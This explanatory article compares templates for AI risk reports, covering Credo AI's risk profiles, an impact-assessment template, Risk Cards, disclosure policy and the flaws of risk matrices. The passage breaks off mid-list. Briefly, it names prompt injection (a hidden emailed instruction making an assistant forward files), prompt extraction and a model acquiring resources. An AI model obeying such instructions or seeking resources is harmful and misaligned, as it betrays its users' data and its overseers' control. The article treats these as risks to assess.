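# Standardised AI risk reports: risks, mitigations, evaluations and certifications in one template

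## What an AI risk report is for

An AI risk report describes what could go wrong with an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system. It usually also covers what the developer has done to prevent harm, how the model or system has been tested, and which laws or technical standards it meets. AI companies publish these reports under several names and in many formats. A standardised report follows a template with fixed sections and fields, so that readers can find the same information in the same place for every product and compare products.

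Standardised reporting is older than AI. American food manufacturers print nutrition facts in a common format, and publicly traded companies file accounts under common rules. The nutrition label in particular has inspired many campaigners for AI transparency. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as much as a warning as a model, for reasons discussed below.

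### Readers and their decisions

Five groups need a risk report, and each has a different decision to make. A buyer, such as a hospital's procurement office, must decide whether to buy a product and from which vendor. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, must decide which tasks to give it, what staff should check and when to switch it off. Regulators want to know whether the developer has met its legal duties and which companies deserve a closer look. Outside researchers look for claims they can check and tests that nobody has run. A member of the public may want to know whether to rely on a chatbot's answer, or whether to object when the local council starts using one.

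Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), in *AI Risk Profiles*, argued that risk is a concept managers, regulators and engineers can share. Both worked at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they wrote mainly for corporate buyers and regulators. Managers without technical training already weigh the chance of bad events when they compare costs and benefits. Regulators already impose stricter legal duties where risk is higher, and engineers can treat risk as a quantity to estimate.

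Even with a shared language, one document may not serve every reader. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) argues that outside developers, lay users and regulators all read descriptions of what a system can and cannot do, and that requiring disclosure does not make those descriptions relevant or understandable to any of them. Too little information leaves readers dissatisfied, and too much can overload them and lower their trust.

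Some evidence suggests that current transparency practices suit the people who build AI products better than the people who use them. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, mainly accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of end-users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The survey covered transparency in general, from labels on AI-generated content to independent audits, and the researchers recruited many participants through a paid online panel or through acquaintances, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap between builders and end-users is still plausible, because builders decide what to document and in what form.

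### Risk, model, system and use

In everyday speech a risk is anything that might go wrong. Risk reports need something narrower. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Sherman and Eisenberg use a more mathematical version, the expected value of the possible adverse outcomes. If harm number *i* has probability *pᵢ* and severity *sᵢ*, then

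risk = *p₁s₁* + *p₂s₂* + *p₃s₃* + …

A hypothetical customer-service chatbot gives wrong advice to one customer in 100, at a cost of €20 each time, and leaks the card details of one customer in 100,000, at a cost of €5,000. Multiplying probability by cost gives €0.20 per customer for the wrong advice and €0.05 for the leaks, so by this measure the advice is the bigger risk. A bank might still worry more about the leaks, and the legal definition allows this because it does not require assessors to multiply probability by severity. The inputs are also hard to obtain. Sherman and Eisenberg concede that without records of actual harm, any risk score depends on how the assessor chooses to weigh one danger against another.

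It also matters whether a risk comes from a model, a system or a use. A model is a trained mathematical object that turns an input into an output. A large language model, for instance, takes in text and produces more text. A system is the working product built around one or more models, including its interface, instructions, filters and databases. A use is what somebody does with the system, and to whom.

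Suppose a developer trains a language model that absorbs racial stereotypes from its training text. A software company builds the model into an assistant that summarises documents. One employer uses the assistant to shorten meeting minutes, and another uses it to rank job applicants. Both employers have the same model and the same system, but only the second is likely to deny somebody a job because of the stereotypes. Someone who tests the model alone can find the stereotypes, but cannot judge how probable or severe the harm is without knowing how the model will be used.

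The AI Act follows this logic and sorts systems into four categories of risk, largely by what people use them for. But *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found that existing assessments typically examine a model, system or service and mention its uses only briefly. Assessing risk by use is harder for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot list every use in advance. Sherman and Eisenberg therefore ask report writers to consider harms from any use of the system, including uses the developer never intended.

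### The documents that came before

Four kinds of document preceded the unified risk report, and each covers part of the ground.

In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record where training data came from and what is in it. Datasheets are useful for understanding the data but are a limited guide to the finished model. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples extra weight or otherwise adjust the training.

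Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, technical details and ethical considerations. Model cards became popular, although developers fill them in unevenly. Sherman and Eisenberg objected that the format has no standard way to describe risks and that readers need a fair amount of technical knowledge to understand it. They also thought its emphasis on intended use suits single-purpose models better than general-purpose ones, where much of the concern is about foreseeable but unintended uses.

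The algorithmic impact assessment starts from the people a system might affect. Reisman and colleagues set out a version in 2018 to inform regulators about harms from algorithms, and researchers drew on the assessments that planners and lawyers already used for environmental protection and human rights. According to a review that Bogucka and colleagues cite, there were 38 versions by 2021, mostly about human rights and ethics, with little agreement on topics or format. Bogucka and colleagues note that the assessments often omit subjects such as environmental and economic effects, use vocabulary that only some readers understand, and lack questions derived from the law.

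The system card is the longer safety document that a developer publishes with a major model release. Early documents of a similar kind were the technical reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their most powerful systems. In 2023, Sherman and Eisenberg credited these reports with explaining design decisions and test results, but found them difficult for non-technical readers and wanted more on data sources, safety evaluations and third-party assessments. They also noted the lack of a standard list of risks. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a developer considered a danger and dismissed it or never thought of it.

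A hospital buyer who reads all four documents and learns that a product might leak patient data may still need to find out what the developer did to stop it, whether anyone tested the fix, and whether the product complies with privacy law. Sherman and Eisenberg proposed the AI Risk Profile to put those answers in one template. Alongside the risks, it records mitigations (measures that make a harm less likely or less severe), evaluations (tests of the model or its safeguards) and certifications (statements by independent bodies that a product or organisation meets a named standard). Sherman and Eisenberg were promoting their own template, which may have influenced their criticism of the older documents. Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs, who were proposing a different template, similarly complained that readers must repeatedly gather information from separate assessments of models,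 systems and algorithms.

### The disclosure chain

Even a complete and well-organised report makes no one safer until somebody acts on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) gave a now-standard account of how this happens. They studied eighteen policies of what they call targeted transparency, in which governments require companies or agencies to publish particular facts to bring about a particular improvement, such as less food poisoning. None of the eighteen concerned AI, but the case for risk reports depends on the same reasoning.

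In this account, the discloser, here the developer, publishes information. Readers understand it and change their choices, perhaps by buying another product or pressing for a change in this one. The discloser notices, works out why, and improves the product or practice. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that merely has effects from one that is effective. If shoppers read the nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease.

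Los Angeles County's restaurant grades illustrate the whole chain. Health inspectors score each restaurant on about a hundred criteria, and the restaurant posts the resulting letter grade at its entrance. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat and need no training to understand it. In the research that Fung and colleagues reviewed, revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. They conclude that people use information when it is valuable to them, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. The same is true of how disclosers use information about their customers' reactions.

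Disclosure can fail at every step, starting with publication. A discloser may publish nothing, or something false, or something too vague to use. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random in 1994, it found that 48% of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. According to Shen and colleagues, regulators then gave up random checks. Statements about AI training data can be even harder to verify. An outsider cannot find out by querying a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data, and a developer can nominally comply with a phrase as vague as "publicly available online content".

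Readers may also fail to understand the information they get. American employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals in the workplace, and in one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Journalists reading factories' pollution reports assumed that factories releasing more pounds of chemicals were more dangerous to health, so they named the wrong factories as the worst polluters.

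Understanding a risk is of little use to people who have no alternative. A worker may understand a chemical data sheet perfectly and still be unable to change jobs. Shen and colleagues see a parallel in AI. If developers train every capable model on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has nowhere else to go. Even when people do have a choice, it may protect only those who make it. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007) argue in *Transparency Policies*, a policy brief from the same research, that disclosure suits only problems where it is acceptable to reduce the risk for some people and not others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of requiring labels because lead harms people who never bought the fuel. Many AI harms also fall on people who did not choose the product. A job applicant whom a biased system ranks last did not select the system and could not have used a better report to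 avoid it.

Developers may not notice that readers have reacted, or may misread the reason. A food company can blame a rival's advertising for a fall in sales when shoppers were responding to the label. Other companies notice but cannot act soon, because their products take years to redesign. Fung and colleagues put the design cycle of a car at three to four years. Some organisations and professionals improve their figures without improving the underlying practice. Certain factories achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it, and some surgeons under pressure from published death rates may have avoided the sickest patients.

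However, the chain can work without every member of the public taking part. Few mortgage applicants read the data on lending by race, sex and income that American banks must publish, but community groups and regulators have used it to expose discrimination and press banks for change. They had most success when a bank wanted approval for a merger. Outside researchers and journalists could use AI risk reports in the same way. Companies may also act on what they disclose before anyone else reacts. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) report in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies cut their toxic emissions before the press or public had responded to the figures.

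Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure policies that had enough research behind them to judge. They rated three highly effective: corporate financial reporting, the Los Angeles restaurant grades and mortgage lending disclosure. They rated nutrition labels, pollution reports and workplace chemical sheets moderately effective, and hospital safety reports and advance notice of plant closures ineffective. These ratings are judgements about a mixed literature, and the book's own table lists several studies that found the hospital reports effective. The ratings support the modest claim that disclosure sometimes works, and that its success varies a good deal with how well the information fits the decisions of those who disclose it and those who use it.

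In their policy brief, Weil and colleagues credit part of the success of company accounts, restaurant grades and nutrition labels to measures that are easy to compare, and blame confusing measures for the weakness of reports on drinking water and workplace hazards. A template can provide a common format, but it cannot by itself produce agreement on what to measure. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools where there is no such agreement. Disclosure without a set format also has a poor record. Shen and colleagues note that California's free-form privacy disclosures have been judged "functionally useless", and the state's law on training data gives developers the same freedom to choose their form of disclosure.

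## The four-part template and how it was designed

The AI Risk Profile is meant to be read before an organisation starts using a system. Sherman and Eisenberg published the template in September 2023, revised it for a conference in 2024, and tried it out on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. Credo AI, the governance software company where they worked, hosts the five profiles on its website. The companies that make the products did not help write the profiles.

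### What each part contains

A profile opens with an executive summary of the main risks. The introduction then describes the system, its inputs and outputs, and the developer's intended uses. It also discusses the developer's reputation and influential outsiders such as investors.

Risks and mitigations come next and form the core of the profile. This section starts with a summary table of nine risk categories, with one column marking whether each risk is present and another marking whether the developer has built in any mitigation. Below the table, the writer describes the risk scenarios for each category in turn, which are concrete accounts of how the system could lead to a particular harm. Sherman and Eisenberg caution that reducing a risk does not eliminate it.

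The evaluations part consists mainly of benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. Most of the scores come from the developer. Sherman and Eisenberg make the report's writer responsible for explaining what each score means for somebody deciding whether to use the system. The last part covers certifications and compliance. For their examples, they checked each system against eight laws and standards that matter to large companies, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, California's consumer privacy law and SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data.

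The nine categories appear below, with examples from Credo AI's *Github Copilot* (2023). GitHub Copilot is a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

| Category | What it covers | In the GitHub Copilot profile |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse and misuse | Malicious or irresponsible use, such as deepfakes or cyberattacks | An unskilled hacker could generate attack code |
| Compliance | Breaches of laws, regulations and ethical guidelines, including copyright | Copilot might reproduce licensed code without attribution |
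| Environmental and societal impact | Lost jobs, effects on mental health, manipulation, energy use and emissions | Training used energy, and demand for programmers might fall |
| Explainability and transparency | Whether people can understand the system's outputs, and how open the developer is | Copilot gives no reasons for its suggestions |
| Fairness and bias | Decisions that systematically disadvantage some people | Copilot probably works less well for people who do not write in English |
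| Long-term and existential risk | Speculative harm to civilisation from future advanced systems | Not applicable |
| Performance and robustness | Whether the system does its job, including with unusual or hostile inputs | Suggested code may contain bugs |
| Privacy | Intrusion through the data a system collects, how it processes them or what it concludes | Copilot might reproduce names and contact details from its training data |
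| Security | Weaknesses that let outsiders steal, corrupt or block data or systems | Suggested code may contain security holes |

According to Credo AI's *Our Methodology for Developing the Profiles*, the team derived these categories from existing frameworks and from research on generative AI. The categories overlap. For example, a credit-scoring system that discriminates falls under fairness, compliance and societal impact, and the Copilot profile lists insecure code under both performance and security. Sherman and Eisenberg accept the overlap because they would rather name a risk twice than miss it. That is reasonable for a list meant to prompt the writer's memory, but anyone who adds up the risks across categories will count some more than once. Physical injury has no category of its own, so a profile of a surgical robot would probably have to list it under performance.

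### From public documents to a finished profile

To write the Copilot profile, Credo AI first collected public information about the product. The profile's twelve references include GitHub's FAQ page and user research, OpenAI's paper on Codex (the model that then powered Copilot), an academic study of Copilot's code, and the website of a class action over copyright. For other products, the team also looked at marketing pages, press releases and regulatory notices.

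The writers then judged whether each possible risk scenario applied, using a rough sense of its probability and impact. They had no formula or cut-off, and Sherman and Eisenberg concede that this leaves a lot of room for subjectivity. They included scenarios that seemed plausible and relevant to buyers or regulators, and emphasised those that had attracted public attention in recent months, so somebody writing a year later would probably have chosen differently.

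The copyright scenario shows how this worked. GitHub said that Copilot had learned from publicly available code but did not specify which code. Some public code carries a "copyleft" licence, which allows reuse only on certain conditions. Credo AI reasoned that Copilot might reproduce such code without proper attribution, and noted that courts were considering whether this was legal. Credo AI also found a mitigation in GitHub's documentation, a filter that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code on GitHub, and hides close matches. But GitHub published nothing on how well the filter worked, and Credo AI could not establish whether it was switched on by default for organisations.

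Where Credo AI lacked information about Copilot, it used information about similar systems. It could not directly estimate how much energy OpenAI had used to train Codex, so it used the figure for Meta's LLaMA-13B, a model of similar size. Training that model consumed about 59 megawatt-hours, roughly what five American households use in a year. Credo AI treated this as a lower bound for Codex because Meta trained its model later, with better hardware and more experience. The inference is shaky because energy use also depends on the amount of training data, which Credo AI did not compare for the two models.

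Sherman and Eisenberg judge mitigations against a hypothetical developer who trains a model purely for performance, runs it on public cloud servers, makes no effort to cut emissions, and sets permissive rules on data use. A tick in the mitigation column means the real developer has done something more than this. The standard is low enough that the mitigations in the Copilot profile include carbon credits bought by Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and accessibility tests that GitHub mentioned without reporting any results.

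The Credo AI team recorded a potential "unmitigated risk" when they found no mitigation. They could not be sure there was none, because a developer may have safeguards that it does not advertise. In its detailed discussion of Copilot, Credo AI pointed to mitigations for compliance, environmental impact, fairness, privacy and security, but none for misuse, explainability or performance.

The evaluations came from several sources and did not all test the same system. OpenAI had tested Codex on 164 programming problems, and the model solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. GitHub had tested Copilot with 95 programmers and found that it sped up one task by 55%. By the time Credo AI wrote the profile, GitHub had replaced the original Codex with an updated version, so OpenAI's figure probably no longer described the product on sale. Credo AI told readers this, which is the kind of explanation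 Sherman and Eisenberg ask for.

Credo AI relied on the certifications GitHub advertised and referred readers to GitHub's general security page. Twelve days after the profile's last update, GitHub (2023) opened a Trust Center with information for organisations considering Copilot. In an undated statement there, GitHub acknowledged that its existing audits and certifications did not include Copilot. A buyer who saw GitHub's certificates in a profile of Copilot could easily have assumed that they covered the product.

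Credo AI used ChatGPT to draft the product description and intended uses from GitHub's documentation, and Claude to draft a conclusion summarising the rest of the profile. Staff checked and edited the results. Sherman and Eisenberg hoped that AI would take over more of the work of collecting and condensing information, while experts continued to make the value judgements.

### A template for a single use

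Bogucka and colleagues built their impact assessment report around one use of a system. The first of its five sections breaks that use into five components: its purpose, the technical capability it relies on, the field it belongs to, the people who run the system and the people it affects. For example, if an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, the purpose is to shortlist candidates, the capability is scoring text and the field is recruitment. The personnel department runs the system, and it affects the applicants. The section also covers the system's technical parts, its data, its evaluations during development, deployment and use, and the teams responsible.

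The first three sections cover risks, mitigations and benefits, each grouped by whether the effects come from the technology itself, people's interaction with it, or its wider impact on society and the environment. Practitioners had found this grouping, which researchers at Google DeepMind devised, easier to work with than the lists of affected parties in laws and standards. The writer also estimates each risk's likelihood and level of harm. The last section, on governance, gives the company's registered office, any compliance certificates and contact details for reporting a problem.

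The report therefore contains everything in Sherman and Eisenberg's four parts but arranges it differently. Evaluations are in the description of the system, and certificates are at the end beside the company's address. The report also adds a description of benefits, which helps readers who have to weigh them against the risks but gives the developer space to promote its product.

Besides the EU AI Act, the researchers based the template on the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. All three shaped fields throughout the report. For example, the five components of a use supply the information that an assessor needs under the AI Act, and the likelihood and harm levels serve ISO 42001. Bogucka and colleagues contrasted this with templates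 that confine legal matters to a separate section. Their approach puts the legal reason for concern next to the risk, but a separate section makes it quicker to find out which laws and standards a product meets.

After interviewing two compliance experts, the researchers ran sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six more compliance experts, revising the template as they went. They stopped at the fifth version, when the sessions no longer produced significant new suggestions. To fill in the template, they wrote 32 short statements on the system's use, data, teams, risks, mitigations and benefits, and linked each to passages in the three documents. A researcher and a designer who had worked on an AI meeting app responded to the statements. Two of the paper's authors placed the responses in the template, and two compliance experts checked the result.

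The researchers then showed the finished report to eight other practitioners and five other compliance experts. Each participant also read a baseline report on the same app. The baseline was modelled on the usual structure of existing impact assessments and had almost the same content, but it described the use in full sentences, grouped the risks differently and left out the benefits. Participants rated their agreement with twelve statements about each report, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

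The new report averaged between 3.8 and 4.5 on the twelve statements, and the baseline between 2.0 and 4.4. Participants thought the new report had more of the information needed under all three documents and gave a fuller picture of the system and its effects. Of the three documents, the new report scored lowest on the EU AI Act, even though the template's designers promoted its close fit with legislation. Participants found both reports easy to navigate. The two scored almost the same on several statements, and the baseline scored slightly higher on one.

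These results are encouraging but limited. With 13 participants, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by almost 0.08. All eight practitioners worked at the company that developed the template, and the participants already knew something about the laws and standards involved. The baseline could hardly do well on the statement about realistic benefits, because it listed none. Participants also rated how easy the template would be to fill in after only reading a completed example. The study supports the view that specialists prefer this layout for this app, but it did not test whether they would find more risks or make better decisions with it.

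### Model, system, use or risk

Templates differ most in what a single report covers. A report on a model saves work because every company that builds on the model can reuse it. The weakness of such a report is that the danger depends on how the model is used, as with the model that absorbed racial stereotypes. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* that false statements may be a high risk in answers about politics and a low one in creative writing.

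Sherman and Eisenberg report on systems rather than models, which suits buyers because they buy systems. A report on Codex alone, for example, would omit the filters that are part of GitHub Copilot. But the writer of a report may know much more about the model than about the product around it. In its report *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Credo AI relied partly on its assessment of GPT-4, the OpenAI model inside the product. Credo AI acknowledged that Microsoft might have added its own safeguards, but Microsoft had not advertised any.

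Products also change quickly. The 2023 profile covers a tool that suggests lines of code and whole functions. GitHub now documents a command-line version of Copilot, a kit for building software on top of it, and agents that can delegate work to other agents. The old profile doesn't cover what might go wrong when an agent runs tools by itself. Sherman and Eisenberg wanted users to revise profiles after deployment, using databases of AI incidents, but Credo AI's Copilot profile is still dated July 2023.

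A report on a single use, as Bogucka and colleagues proposed, gives the firmest basis for estimating probability and severity. But a company that uses one assistant for twenty purposes may need twenty reports, and a developer of a general-purpose model could never finish reporting on every use. Such reports can also become outdated when the world changes, even if the software stays the same. A compliance expert in the study mentioned a national system for assessing people's chances in the labour market, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. Credo AI made a similar concession about its own profiles, which gave only a high-level overview of each product because the company could not analyse the risks in more detail without knowing the customer's context. It recommended its software for that more detailed analysis.

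Derczynski and colleagues proposed Risk Cards, each of which describes one risk from language models. A card states who the risk could harm and how, what has to happen before the harm occurs, and the evidence for it, and gives an example of a harmful output. One card covers prompt extraction, which means getting a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The developer could lose money or reputation, but only if an outsider obtains the real instructions, recognises them and uses them. Conditions like these help an assessor judge whether a risk matters for a particular product.

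To assess a product, an auditor defines how people will use it, selects the relevant cards and chooses assessors with suitable expertise. For each card, the assessors manually try to make the model produce the harm and record both failed and successful attempts. They then write a report and add any new examples to the shared collection, so that a hospital and a bank, for example, can use the same knowledge about leaks of personal data.

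On its own, though, a card gives a buyer no information about a particular product. Derczynski and colleagues advise against naming the model that produced the example, because models change quickly. No company is responsible for keeping a card up to date. Testing by hand costs money and exposes assessors to disturbing text. The starter set also leaves out dangers without documented harm, which keeps it credible but makes it slow to cover new ones. Sherman and Eisenberg included anything plausible, so they were more likely to raise false alarms but less likely to miss a real danger.

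Designers can combine these approaches. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers separate templates for models and applications under the EU AI Act. The researchers tried the model template on a neural network that picks out human figures in photographs, and the application template on a system that monitors safety on construction sites. Separate templates let each company report on what it knows best, but a buyer must again combine several documents. For general-purpose AI, the most workable arrangement is probably a system report from the developer and a short supplement from the deployer on each use, with both taking their scenarios from Risk Cards or a similar shared source.

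### Fixed and flexible parts

Sherman and Eisenberg wanted a structure that was "standard, yet flexible". They fixed the nine categories and let the writer choose the scenarios, the evaluations and the level of detail. Their five examples show one weakness in the fixed categories and another in the freedom left to the writer.

The fixed half was too coarse to separate the products well. Credo AI's *AI Vendor Risk Profiles* compares five products and lists the same eight risks for all of them. A buyer choosing between a coding assistant and an image generator would learn from that column only that both have problems. The ninth category, long-term and existential risk, applies to Claude and OpenAI's GPT models but not to Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though Copilot runs on GPT-4. Credo AI might have defended this by arguing that an office assistant gives people less freedom than direct access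 to the model. A numerical score could separate the products better, but it would be only as reliable as the scorer's weighing of one danger against another.

The flexible half holds more information, but in a form that is harder to compare. Credo AI sorted Midjourney's mitigations into those that come with the service, those that depend on an agreement or subscription, and those that users can set up themselves. This division helps readers see who has to act, but the Copilot profile lacks it. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the only measure under the mitigations heading is prompt engineering, which means users word their requests carefully. A reader comparing the two Copilots would find under the same heading measures that a company has taken in one profile and advice for customers in the other.

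The template's flexibility also lets writers add topics its designers did not plan for. The GitHub Copilot profile has a section, outside the template's four parts, on whether an employer can monitor and restrict its staff's use of the tool. Credo AI found that employers could not see how staff used it and could adjust few of the controls. A deployer may need this information more than any benchmark score.

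Bogucka and colleagues went further and let writers add, remove or rearrange whole sections. Their practitioners had asked for this because some sections do not apply to some systems or to early stages of development. But it also tempts developers to omit embarrassing sections, and readers cannot tell why a section is missing. Even making a row compulsory does not solve this if the writer can fill it with "N/A", as Credo AI did for Copilot's long-term risks without giving a reason.

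A better rule would be to keep every heading and require a sentence of explanation wherever the writer has nothing to report. Designers could also require the details that readers need to compare products, such as the product version, date, assumed use and source of each claim, and leave the choice of scenarios open. Nobody has yet shown that readers can compare products well with either template. Sherman and Eisenberg published no test with readers, and the participants in Bogucka and colleagues' study read two reports about the same app.

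## Reporting risks and the measures taken against them

### Finding and choosing scenarios

Sherman and Eisenberg look for risk scenarios from the top down. The report's writer takes each of the nine risk categories and asks how the system could cause that kind of harm. Suppose a small accounting firm uses an AI assistant to prepare and email its invoices. Under performance, the writer might note that the assistant could get an amount wrong. Under privacy, it could send one client's tax file to a stranger. Under security, an outsider could email the firm a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant forward the firm's files. Without the list, the writer might think only of wrong amounts, because those happen every week.

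Writers who work from a list of risks may overlook those it leaves out. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk that governments, companies and non-profit bodies had published by November 2022. Eleven of them stated which ethical principles they followed. All eleven covered human wellbeing, ten covered fairness and nine covered privacy and security, but only five covered contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision that an AI system makes about them. The AI Risk Profile has no category for contestability, so a writer could work through all nine of its categories for a system that rejects benefit claims without considering how a claimant would appeal.

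Another method is to break a scenario into components. Most of the frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed consider the hazard (the source of the harm), the exposure (the people or things within its reach) and the vulnerability (how badly it would hurt them). For the misdirected tax file, the hazard is an assistant that picks the wrong recipient. The exposure depends on how many clients' files the assistant can open, and the vulnerability on what a stranger could do with them. Thinking about each component can reveal scenarios that the categories missed and suggest remedies. For example, if the assistant only writes invoices, the firm could stop it from opening tax files.

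Neither method includes a rule for choosing which scenarios to keep. An imaginative writer can find a privacy scenario for almost any product, which is probably one reason Credo AI's five profiles all list the same eight risks. Sherman and Eisenberg set no cut-off, but they expected the field to develop lists of common scenarios and conventions on how serious a scenario must be before a report includes it.

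A writer can state such a threshold without waiting for a convention. For example, a report might include every scenario with more than a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, and every scenario that could cost more than €1 million, however unlikely. Readers may think the threshold is too high, but they will know what a missing scenario means. The writer could also list the scenarios that fell below the threshold and briefly explain why.

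Relevance depends on the reader too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as AI models that help somebody build a biological weapon. That is reasonable for a document aimed at people who worry about catastrophes, but the accounting firm would find nothing in it about misdirected tax files, even if its assistant ran on an Anthropic model.

### Four ways to state the size of a risk

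The reader will want to know which of the chosen scenarios matter most. Suppose the invoice assistant poses two risks on any working day. Risk A is that it sends a tax file to a stranger, which has a probability of 0.001 and would cost the firm €10,000. Risk B is that it makes a mistake in an invoice, which has a probability of 0.3 and would cost €5 of staff time to correct. Nobody would know these numbers so exactly in practice, but they let us compare what information each way of reporting loses.

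The simplest report marks each risk as present or absent, so readers can't tell which risks are larger. Sherman and Eisenberg chose this method for their summary table because they considered it more conservative than a score, but they admitted that it could mislead. A remote possibility, such as a language model learning to acquire resources for itself, gets the same mark as an immediate problem, such as the same model bringing racial stereotypes into hiring decisions.

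They also considered counting the scenarios that apply. The count depends on how finely the writer divides them. A and B are one scenario each, but if the writer lists wrong amounts, wrong dates and wrong addresses separately, B becomes three scenarios without any change in the assistant. If the count is reported as a share of all the scenarios considered, adding far-fetched scenarios that do not apply makes the product look safer. For example, if four scenarios out of ten apply, adding ten far-fetched ones lowers the share from 40% to 20%.

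Many organisations score risks on a grid, usually called a risk matrix. The assessor puts likelihood and severity into bands and multiplies the band numbers. On a three-by-three grid, a likelihood below 0.01 might score 1, one between 0.01 and 0.1 might score 2, and anything higher 3. Losses below €100 might score 1, those between €100 and €1,000 might score 2, and larger ones 3. Risk A, which is unlikely but severe, then scores 1 × 3 = 3, and risk B, which is likely but minor, scores 3 × 1 = 3. The two risks tie even though the scores include both likelihood and severity.

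Risk A has an expected loss of 0.001 × €10,000 = €10 per working day. This is almost seven times the expected loss from risk B, which is 0.3 × €5 = €1.50 per working day.

Suppose the firm installs a filter that checks the recipient's address before the assistant sends a file. The filter makes A less likely, but the firm does not know by how much. The reduction could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

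| Measure | Risk B | Risk A, no filter | Risk A, filter stops 20% | Risk A, filter stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Present | Present | Present, mitigated | Present, mitigated |
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score on the grid | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected loss per working day | €1.50 | €10 | €8 | €0.50 |

With the filter in place, A's residual risk is between €0.50 and €8 a day. A and B are equal if the filter reduces A by 85%, and A is still larger if the reduction is smaller. A reader who sees only a tick in a "mitigated" box therefore cannot tell which risk is larger. A manager who sees that A has a mitigation and B has none will naturally attend to B first, even though A may still be the larger risk.

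One weakness of expected loss is that, as an average, it can obscure the risk of a single loss large enough to ruin a firm. A firm with €8,000 in the bank could survive a wrong invoice every day for years, but might not survive one leaked tax file.

Getting the numbers is the bigger difficulty. The firm could estimate the likelihood of B within a few months by counting mistakes. For A, it would need about 3,000 working days without a leak, or roughly twelve years, to be 95% confident that the daily likelihood was below 0.001. If the true likelihood is 0.0001, A's expected cost is €1 a day, which is less than B's. If it is 0.01, A's expected cost is €100 a day. Multiplying likelihood by severity matters most for rare disasters, but there is the least evidence about how likely they are.

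For catastrophes that have never happened, there may be no record to count. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of environmental alarm who disclaim any expertise in AI, urges readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind precise-looking estimates of catastrophe. That is good advice even for readers who take such risks more seriously than the two sceptics do. Sherman and Eisenberg hoped for a future scoring method in which the assessor applies subjective weights openly. A simple version is to print a range for the likelihood and a range for the loss, with a source for each, and let the reader multiply them.

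### What is wrong with risk matrices

Risk matrices are common in fields as different as terrorism analysis and road building. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that little research had rigorously tested whether the matrices improve decisions, and then examined their mathematics.

One problem with risk matrices is poor resolution. According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. On the accounting firm's grid, a risk with a likelihood of 0.009 and a loss of €1 million falls in the same cell as A, although its expected loss of €9,000 a day is 900 times A's.

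A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Risk C, with a likelihood of 0.02 and a loss of €150, falls into the middle band on both scales and scores 4, so it ranks above A even though its expected loss is only €3. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from an American military standard similarly reverses the order of two fuel leaks.

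These errors become systematic when the more likely risks are also less severe. Cox illustrated this with a two-by-two grid that divides likelihood and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5. Suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it low. Its size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its size is only 0.065. The grid reverses the order of every such pair of low-rated and medium-rated risks, whereas tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Many AI products probably have roughly this pattern of risks, with frequent small errors and rare serious ones.

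Cox also worked out when the colours on a matrix can agree with the underlying quantities. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives a plain account of the result. Cox asked for three things:

- every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell;
- a small rise in likelihood and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red;
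- cells containing risks of similar size should have the same colour as far as possible.

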